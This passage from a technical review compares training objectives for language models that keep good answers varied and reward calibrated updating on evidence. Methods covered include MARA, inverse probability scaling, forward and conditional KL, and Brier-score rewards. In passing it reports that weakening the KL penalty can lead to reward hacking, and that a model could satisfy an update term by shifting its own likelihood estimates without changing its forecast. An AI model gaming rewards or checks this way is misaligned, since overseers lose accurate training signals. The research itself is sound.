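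More experience could overcome this. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that a run had an even chance of learning the switch when the expected number of groups of attempts containing a success was about 35. With four to eight times the original budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch at the 1-in-232 level. An earlier stage of training that made alternatives rare could plausibly create the same obstacle, but here the rarity came from the original games, not from a consistency objective.

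The closest result in larger language models comes from Dierking and colleagues. One-sided training made their models less steerable, but the researchers could restore steerability while largely keeping the narrow defaults. A model can therefore give concentrated answers by default and still respond to instructions. However, they tested only whether models adopt a view when instructed to, not whether models change a belief because of evidence.

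None of these studies uses a consistency objective to reduce a model's variety and then measures how much the same model's probabilities change after relevant evidence. The link between reduced variety and a weaker response to evidence is well supported in small artificial models and plausible in larger ones. However, most of the post-trained models in Laubrock's study responded too strongly to a stated base rate, which is a reason not to assume the link.

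## Objectives that penalize both drift and rigidity

A consistency loss penalizes a model for changing its answer but never for keeping one it should change. Ma and colleagues' joint training rewarded both holding an answer under pressure and changing it in response to evidence, though it failed in 7 of 16 cases. Most other work addresses part of the problem, by either keeping several good answers probable or rewarding accurate probabilities.

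### Rewards that spread probability over good answers

Under an ordinary KL penalty, two correct answers with equal rewards keep the odds that the reference model gave them. GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards so that the optimal odds become even. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for a good answer. It then picks an anchor $z$, the good answer that the reference model considers most likely. Rewards below the threshold stay as they are, while every good answer $y$ gets

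$$\bar{R}(y) = R(z) + \beta\big(\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$$

Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimum cancels $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, so every good answer has the same probability. If one correct answer is nine times as likely as another under the reference model and $\beta$ is 0.1, the rarer answer gets a bonus of 0.1 × ln 9, or about 0.22, which makes the two equally likely.

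In the experiment where a model had to produce 1 or 2, many MARA runs ended close to an even split, whereas all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed. The results on open-ended chat are weaker. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward model and compared two versions of MARA with RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO. The training reward was slightly lower with MARA (15.4 and 15.3, against 15.6 with RLOO), but a second reward model scored MARA's answers higher (1.45 and 1.60, against 1.28). MARA also produced more distinct kinds of answer per prompt (4.1 and 4.6, against 3.9), though only the larger gain is clearly more than noise.

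Variety measured with embeddings did not improve: it was 0.220 before training, 0.192 after RLOO, and 0.186 and 0.193 after MARA. GX-Chen and colleagues' summary that MARA improves diversity without losing quality is therefore too strong for this task. One likely reason variety did not improve is that the target is uniform over texts, not ideas, so an idea with a thousand acceptable wordings gets a thousand times the probability of an idea with one. In a third test, on designing drug molecules, MARA found 4 to 12% more distinct high-scoring molecules, but it did not consistently find more groups that differed in structure.

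MARA also ignores differences in quality above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, an answer that scores 0.8 becomes as likely as one that scores 1.

Sinha and colleagues target the update rule instead. Because ordinary training gives common answers more updates, they divide each answer's reward by its current probability. The log-odds between two answers then change at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = (r_i - r_j) - (p_i - p_j)\sum_k r_k$$

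In the earlier case, two correct answers have probabilities of 45% and 5%, and a wrong one has 50%. Ordinary training widens the log-odds gap between the correct answers at a rate of 0.2. Inverse probability scaling narrows it at a rate of 0.8, and the probabilities stop changing when each is proportional to its answer's reward. Unlike the rare-answer bonus in majority-vote training, the scaling gives nothing to a rare wrong answer, because its reward is zero and remains zero when divided by its probability.

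Sinha and colleagues tested the method on a grid with four equally good regions. GRPO put most of its probability on one region, even with an entropy bonus. The scaled version covered all four and reduced the distance from the ideal distribution by 89%. On a four-dimensional grid with 16 such regions, it reduced the distance by only 29%.

Probabilities proportional to rewards are a poor target when many mediocre answers receive some reward. If one answer scores 1 and twenty others score 0.1 each, the model gives the best answer only a third of the time. The target also changes when the same constant is added to every reward. Adding 1 to rewards of 1 and 0 leaves ordinary training unchanged, but it moves this target from 100% and 0% to 67% and 33%.

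In practice, the method estimates an answer's probability from its share of a sampled group, so the developer must be able to tell whether two responses give the same answer. This is easy on a grid, but if every essay in a group counts as a different answer, all the rewards grow by the same factor and the method has no effect.

### Penalties that keep the reference model's variety

Another approach changes the penalty and leaves the rewards alone. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, replace the usual reverse KL with divergences that penalize a model heavily for abandoning answers the reference model gives, such as the forward KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With the forward KL, the penalty is

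$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y)\big] - H(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The last term, the reference model's entropy, is constant. Minimizing the rest is the same as fine-tuning the model on answers sampled from its earlier self, which is why Li, Zhou and colleagues call the penalty a rehearsal mechanism. The penalty can preserve an answer even after the model has stopped sampling it, because the samples come from the reference model. On mathematics and database queries, their method raised both pass@1 and pass@k and kept the model from losing skills on other tasks.

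*SAGE* (2026), which proposes a competing method, views this line of work less favorably. It argues that weakening or replacing the usual KL penalty can improve pass@k but often makes training unstable, which leads to reward hacking or a lower pass@1. Both accounts can be right, since one concerns a particular method and the other a general tendency.

Another drawback of the forward KL is that it discourages the trained model from unlearning the reference model's mistakes, because the reference model's samples include them. In the earlier example with two correct answers at 72% and 8% and a wrong one at 20%, the optimal model at $\beta = 0.1$ still gives the wrong answer 1.8% of the time, compared with 0.001% under the usual penalty.

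Conditional KL avoids this by protecting only the correct responses. If $\rho$ is the model's accuracy, $\pi^{+}$ its distribution over correct responses and $\pi^{-}$ its distribution over wrong ones, the usual penalty splits into three parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho \,\|\, \rho_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \rho\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{+} \,\|\, \pi^{+}_{\mathrm{ref}}) + (1-\rho)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{-} \,\|\, \pi^{-}_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

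Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho \,\|\, \rho_{\mathrm{ref}})$ compares only how often the two models are right. If accuracy rises from 30% to 90% and nothing else changes, this term alone is 0.79 with natural logarithms, so the usual penalty discourages the improvement that training is meant to produce. A penalty on the change in $\pi^{+}$ alone is zero in this case. This explains why Huang, Yan and colleagues could preserve variety among correct responses with less loss of accuracy than under ordinary KL.

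Huang, Yan and colleagues prove that, under a condition on the shape of the entropy function, sampling noise lowers expected entropy when a model repeatedly trains on its own samples. They designed the penalty to counter this effect. Sampling noise also unbalanced Wang and colleagues' path-finding network.

They also predict the same decline when every response earns −1. This is surprising because frequent responses are penalized most often, which should spread probability out. According to their theory, rare sharp drops in entropy outweigh many small increases, and they observed such drops in an experiment.

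Conditional KL needs a way to identify correct responses, and it preserves the reference model's imbalance between them. If the reference model favored one correct solution over another by 9 to 1, the penalty keeps that ratio.

### Separate control of entropy

The KL penalty does two jobs at once. It rewards entropy, and it discourages text that the reference model finds unlikely. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give each job its own coefficient:

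$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{R(y)/\alpha}$$

The cross-entropy $H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is large when the model writes text to which the reference model assigns low probability. Setting $\alpha = \beta$ gives the ordinary objective. In the earlier Pell Grant example, where 80% of raters preferred one answer, the ordinary optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ favored that answer by about a million to one. Raising $\alpha$ alone to 0.2 lowers the odds to about 1,000 to 1, and at $\alpha = 1$ the odds match the raters' 4 to 1.

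Raising $\alpha$ works like raising a temperature that applies to whole responses instead of single tokens. This affects quality because small errors accumulate over a long text. If a higher token temperature raises each token's chance of being nonsense from 0.1% to 1%, the chance that a 200-token reply contains no nonsense tokens falls from 82% to 13%. Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B models with DPO and with a version of their own objective. In chat, their method gave a better trade-off between variety and quality than DPO with a raised token temperature on all nine combinations of measures. It beat more refined sampling methods on six of the nine.

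Standard DPO did best on easy and medium mathematics problems, and it is the better choice for someone who asks only once. The new method helped only on hard problems with many attempts. On the hardest school problems, it beat DPO by 10% when both had 128 attempts per problem, and it matched DPO's 128-attempt result with only 84.

The method also improved models' calibration on two multiple-choice tests while keeping accuracy similar. In some settings, calibration was better than before preference training. Slocum and colleagues prove that at $\alpha = 1$ the objective is a proper scoring rule, weighted by the reference model. But the rule measures how well the model matches raters' preferences. If 80% of raters believe a misconception, the model that matches them best will get that question wrong 80% of the time, so the calibration gains depend on raters mostly preferring true answers.

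Matching raters also means copying their mistakes. In the dataset used for the chat experiments, raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this disagreement is probably random error. They found the best results at values of $\alpha$ between the ordinary setting and 1. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) instead maximizes entropy alone, subject to a constraint on quality. A developer can then specify how good answers must be instead of how much quality to trade for variety.

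The next table gives the optimal model under each objective for the example with two correct answers and one wrong one. It uses $\beta = 0.1$ wherever the objective has a $\beta$.

| Objective | Common correct answer (72% at first) | Rarer correct answer (8%) | Wrong answer (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual KL penalty | 90% | 10% | 0.001% |
| MARA | 50% | 50% | 0.0006% |
| Inverse probability scaling, no KL | 50% | 50% | 0% |
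| Forward KL | 88% | 10% | 1.8% |
| Conditional KL | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Separate entropy control, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 75% | 25% | 0.3% |

The forward and conditional KL do no better than the usual penalty here, but they are more resistant to the noise and uneven updates that push real training away from its optimum.

### Why protecting variety does not produce updating

Each of these objectives applies to one prompt at a time, so none compares a model's answer before evidence with its answer afterward, and none rewards a change of the right size. Some can reduce the change. In the earlier bridge example, a fair probability that the bridge opens by June is 60% before the contractor's bankruptcy and 15% after it. If a reward model rates both "yes" and "no" as good answers before and after the bankruptcy, MARA's target is 50% both times.

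Separate entropy control has a milder form of this problem. With equal rewards and $\alpha$ twice as large as $\beta$, it halves the log-odds of every answer. If the reference model correctly moves from 60% to 15% in response to the news, the trained model would move only from 55% to 30%. The forward and conditional KL preserve the reference model's response to the news, so they don't make a rigid model more responsive.

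Variety still helps indirectly. In the chest game, reinforcement learning could not teach the model to switch tools because the model almost never tried the alternative. If the samples include alternatives, a reward can reinforce them, but variety does not itself provide that reward.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

The simplest way to reward accurate probabilities is to have a model state its confidence and score it. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), which *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* cites as a precursor, Damani, Puri and colleagues add a Brier score to the usual reward for a correct answer. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

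$$c - (q - c)^2$$

If a model states confidence $q$ in an answer that is right with probability $p$, its expected reward is $p^2 - (q-p)^2$. This is highest when $q = p$, so the model does best to state its confidence accurately. The expected reward is then $p^2$, so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right.

Some proper scoring rules combine less well with a reward for correctness than the Brier score does. With a logarithmic score, a model that correctly states a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It would get a higher reward, 0, by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

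A proper scoring rule can also teach a model to update on evidence, if the training prompts contain some. The model gets the best expected score by stating the probability that fits everything in the prompt. A model that ignored a relevant report would state the same probability with and without it, and would lose points in at least one of the two cases. But this works only where outcomes are known, and only for the kinds of evidence in the training data.

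### Training on scientific outcomes

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* tests this idea on 96,000 biological hypotheses with known outcomes. One hypothesis is that encorafenib, a cancer drug, raises the activity of a gene in a line of stomach cancer cells. The model reads up to 16 results from related experiments and states the probability $p$ that the hypothesis is true. The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, one that answers directly and one that reasons first, with the reward $1 - (p - o)^2$, where $o$ is 1 if a separate experiment supported the hypothesis and 0 if not. They used cross-entropy to train a third version, a classifier that outputs a number instead of text.

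Before any training on the task, even GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had Brier scores no better than that of a constant 50% forecast. All three trained versions did better.

The researchers measure each update as a change in log-odds and check whether it was the right size by asking how much more often hypotheses turned out to be supported after large updates than after small ones. A slope of 1 means updates were justified on average, and a lower slope means they were too large. Without training, the version that answers directly had a slope of 0.13, so it might move from 50% to 90% on evidence that justified only 57%. Training raised its slope to 0.89.

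In one test for drift, a strong piece of evidence appears at different positions among nine neutral ones. The order should not matter. Effects are reported in decibans, a logarithmic unit in which adding 10 multiplies the odds by 10 and adding 3 roughly doubles them.

| Version | Effect of putting the evidence first, before → after training | Error in combining opposite evidence, before → after |
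|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | +0.69 → +0.18 | 7.54 → 0.94 |
| Reasons first | +0.20 → −0.27 | 2.87 → 0.98 |
| Classifier | → +1.01 | → 4.16 |

The classifier started from the same model, so its row has no separate starting values. The second column of numbers comes from showing a supporting result together with an equal and opposite one. If a model is consistent, its update on both results together should equal the sum of its updates on each one alone.

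The order effect shrank in the version that answers directly, though the uncertainty ranges before and after training overlap slightly. In the version that reasons first, the effect reversed direction but stayed about the same size. All these effects are small, since 0.69 decibans moves a 50% forecast only to 54%. The gain in combining opposite evidence is larger, since an error of 7.54 decibans can move a 50% forecast to 85%, while an error of 0.94 can move it only to 55%.

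The reward had no term for consistency, so these improvements came from scoring outcomes alone. The classifier was also trained on a proper scoring rule and had the best Brier score, but it showed the largest order effect, and its slope was only 0.41. A model can therefore forecast well on average and still update badly, which is a reason to measure or penalize bad updates directly.

The skill also transferred only partly. When the researchers trained the classifier on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, its probabilities stayed on roughly the right scale, but it was much worse at telling true hypotheses from false ones. By design, half of the hypotheses in every area were true, which may have made the scale easier to carry over.

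### Fine-tuning on Bayesian choices

When a program can calculate the right update, developers can train a model on its output. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies models that Qiu and colleagues trained to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user prefers. It has to infer from these choices how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time.

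One copy of Gemma-2 9B learned from the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian program, and another learned from the user's true choices. The first agreed with the program on 84% of recommendations and the second on 69%, while the model without this training was near chance (33%). Changing the order of the evidence had no significant effect on either trained model.

Training on the program's guesses works better than training on the user's true choices because, after one or two rounds, the evidence often doesn't determine what the user will choose. The true choice is therefore partly noise, while the program's recommendation reflects only what the evidence supports. With enough data, the noise should average out, and training on true choices should teach much the same thing. So the advantage of Bayesian targets is probably that they require fewer examples.

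One limit of the method is that both models gave their top-ranked flight more probability than the ideal program did. This is expected because they were trained on the program's single best recommendation, which is the same whether the program assigned it a probability of 40% or 95%. Training on the program's full probabilities would be a natural fix.

The models also used their beliefs only in part. Tsvilodub and colleagues could read estimates of the user's preferences from the network's internal activity. When they copied these estimates from the model with Bayesian training into the model trained on true choices, the second model's recommendations improved but did not become as good as the first's. Evidently, that model also had trouble turning a belief into a choice.

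### A combined objective

The following objective combines terms for drift, rigidity and accuracy. It is an illustration, not a tested method. For a yes-or-no question, let $p(x)$ be the model's probability of "yes", $x'$ a paraphrase of the question, $e$ a piece of evidence and $o$ the outcome:

$$\lambda_1\, d\big(p(x), p(x')\big) + \lambda_2 \Big[\operatorname{logit} p(x,e) - \operatorname{logit} p(x) - \log \mathrm{LR}(e)\Big]^2 + \lambda_3 \big(p(x,e) - o\big)^2$$

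The logit is the log-odds, and $d$ is the two-way KL loss from the MedGemma experiment. The likelihood ratio $\mathrm{LR}(e)$ is the probability of the evidence $e$ if the answer is "yes", divided by its probability if the answer is "no". By Bayes' theorem, the log-odds should move by exactly $\log \mathrm{LR}(e)$. The coefficients $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ weight the paraphrase, update and outcome terms.

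Suppose the right probability is initially 70% and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1/4. The odds should fall from 7/3 to 7/12, a probability of 7/19, or about 37%. The table shows each term before weighting, with the outcome term averaged over possible outcomes.

| Hypothetical model | First wording | Reworded | After evidence | Paraphrase term | Update term | Outcome term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
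| Sound | 70% | 70% | 37% | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Drifting | 70% | 45% | 37% | 0.13 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Frozen | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 1.92 | 0.34 |
| Overreacting | 70% | 70% | 5% | 0 | 5.79 | 0.33 |
| Overconfident | 99% | 99% | 96% | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |

A consistency loss alone gives the frozen model a perfect score. The update term penalizes both the frozen model and the overreacting one, so it doesn't simply reward large changes.

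The overconfident model is harder to catch. It gives the same probability under both wordings, and its odds fall by the correct factor of four, from 99 to 24.75, so the paraphrase and update terms are both zero. These terms constrain only differences between probabilities, so they don't penalize a wrong starting probability. Only the outcome term penalizes the final probability of 96%, which is far too high.

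The outcome term isn't enough by itself because outcomes are scarce and each one provides little information. In this example, it would take outcomes on about 34 similar questions for the average Brier score to separate the sound model from the frozen one by two standard errors, while the update term separates them on a single question. If outcomes were unlimited and covered every wording, the outcome term would be enough, because a model with the right probability for every prompt neither drifts nor freezes.

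The Brier score also corrects the overconfident model less strongly than the frozen one, although the overconfident model is further from the truth. Its gradient with respect to the log-odds shrinks as a probability approaches 0 or 1, so the gradient is only about a third as large for the overconfident model as for the frozen one. With a logarithmic score, it is nearly twice as large for the overconfident model. The logarithmic score is therefore the better choice for the outcome term in this objective, which has no separate reward for a correct answer.

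### Deciding which changes are relevant

The paraphrase term and the update term are closely related, because a change of wording has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the model should not update on it. Deciding whether a change is relevant therefore means deciding whether its ratio is 1, and a developer who gets this wrong trains the model to ignore evidence or to follow noise.

No fixed rule can set how far a model should move when a user objects, because that depends on how reliable the user is. If users are right 80% of the time on a type of question, a user's "no" has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.8, or 1/4, and should lower the model's confidence in its answer from 70% to 37%, just as the evidence in the table does. If users only guess, the ratio is 1 and the model's confidence should not change. In either case, repeating the objection adds no evidence. A model that treated five repetitions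 from the reliable user as independent evidence would fall from 70% to 0.2%.

In the biology study, domain experts ranked evidence by how closely it related to the hypothesis. The reward did not use this ranking, and even the best-aligned model matched it only loosely, with rank correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. Expert judgment is a reasonable starting point, but ranking evidence by relevance doesn't provide likelihood ratios. For the encorafenib hypothesis, two of the most relevant results concerned the same drug and gene in other cells. The gene's activity fell in lung cancer cells and rose by a similar amount in skin cancer cells. An expert can recognize that both results are relevant without knowing how much either should change a forecast about stomach cancer cells.

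### Finding the likelihood ratio

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) distinguishes tests in which the researchers know how the evidence was generated from tests that rely on the model's own estimates. For the first kind, the researchers built an artificial world of invented proteins and measurements, in which they could calculate the right update or approximate it closely. For the second, they used an animal-guessing game and compared the model's updates with its own stated probabilities.

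Known likelihoods are accurate but mostly come from artificial tasks, where training may be least necessary. Filbry and colleagues found that models without reasoning generally violated Bayes' rule, while recent reasoning models calculated the exact answer when a formula existed. When they could run code, they came close even without a formula. A developer who can write the likelihoods into the prompt may therefore do better by letting the model calculate than by training it with an update term.

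The model's own estimates are available for almost any question, but with them the update term tests whether the model is coherent, not whether it is right. The model can also satisfy the term without updating its forecast. Suppose it gives the evidence a probability of 10% if the answer is "yes" and 40% if it is "no". It can either move its forecast or change both estimates to 25% and leave the forecast unchanged. Taking the estimates from a fixed copy of the model would prevent this, but it would also preserve that copy's errors.

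A third source for the ratio is a large set of past cases. If a type of report appeared before 10% of successes and 40% of failures, its ratio is about 1/4. This method fails for rare events, which have few past cases, and for reports that repeat one another. Training also passes any error in the ratio to the model. If a developer uses 1/2 where 1/4 is right, the model is trained to stop at 54% when it should reach 37%.

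### Creative and contested questions

A request for a story has no outcome to score and no likelihood ratio. The nearest thing to evidence is a new instruction. If a user asks for a story and then adds that it must take place in winter, every story should change to meet the condition, but the stories that meet it should stay as varied as before. One possible target is the model's earlier distribution restricted to stories that satisfy the instruction:

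$$\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y) \times \mathbf{1}[y \text{ takes place in winter}]$$

This is Bayes' theorem with a likelihood of 1 for winter stories and 0 for all others. A rigid model would keep writing summer stories, and a collapsed one would write the same winter story every time. A developer could replace the outcome term with a judge of quality and one of the objectives that protect variety among good answers. If the old distribution contained almost no winter stories, the target would need a broader source of examples.

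For contested questions, survey answers can replace outcomes in scoring. Slocum and colleagues imagine a poll on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. Under a proper scoring rule applied to individual answers from such a poll, a model gets the best average score by reproducing these shares. A model that chose the minimum wage 99% of the time would score worse, even though it nearly always agreed with the largest group.

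Someone still has to choose whom to survey, and the shares measure popularity, not the strength of the arguments. A user may also prefer one answer that explains all four proposals to a random draw from them. A single poll also doesn't show how far the shares should move after new evidence, such as a study of how minimum wages affect employment. Researchers could survey people before and after they read the study, but people can be dogmatic too, and a model trained to match them would learn to update as little as they do.
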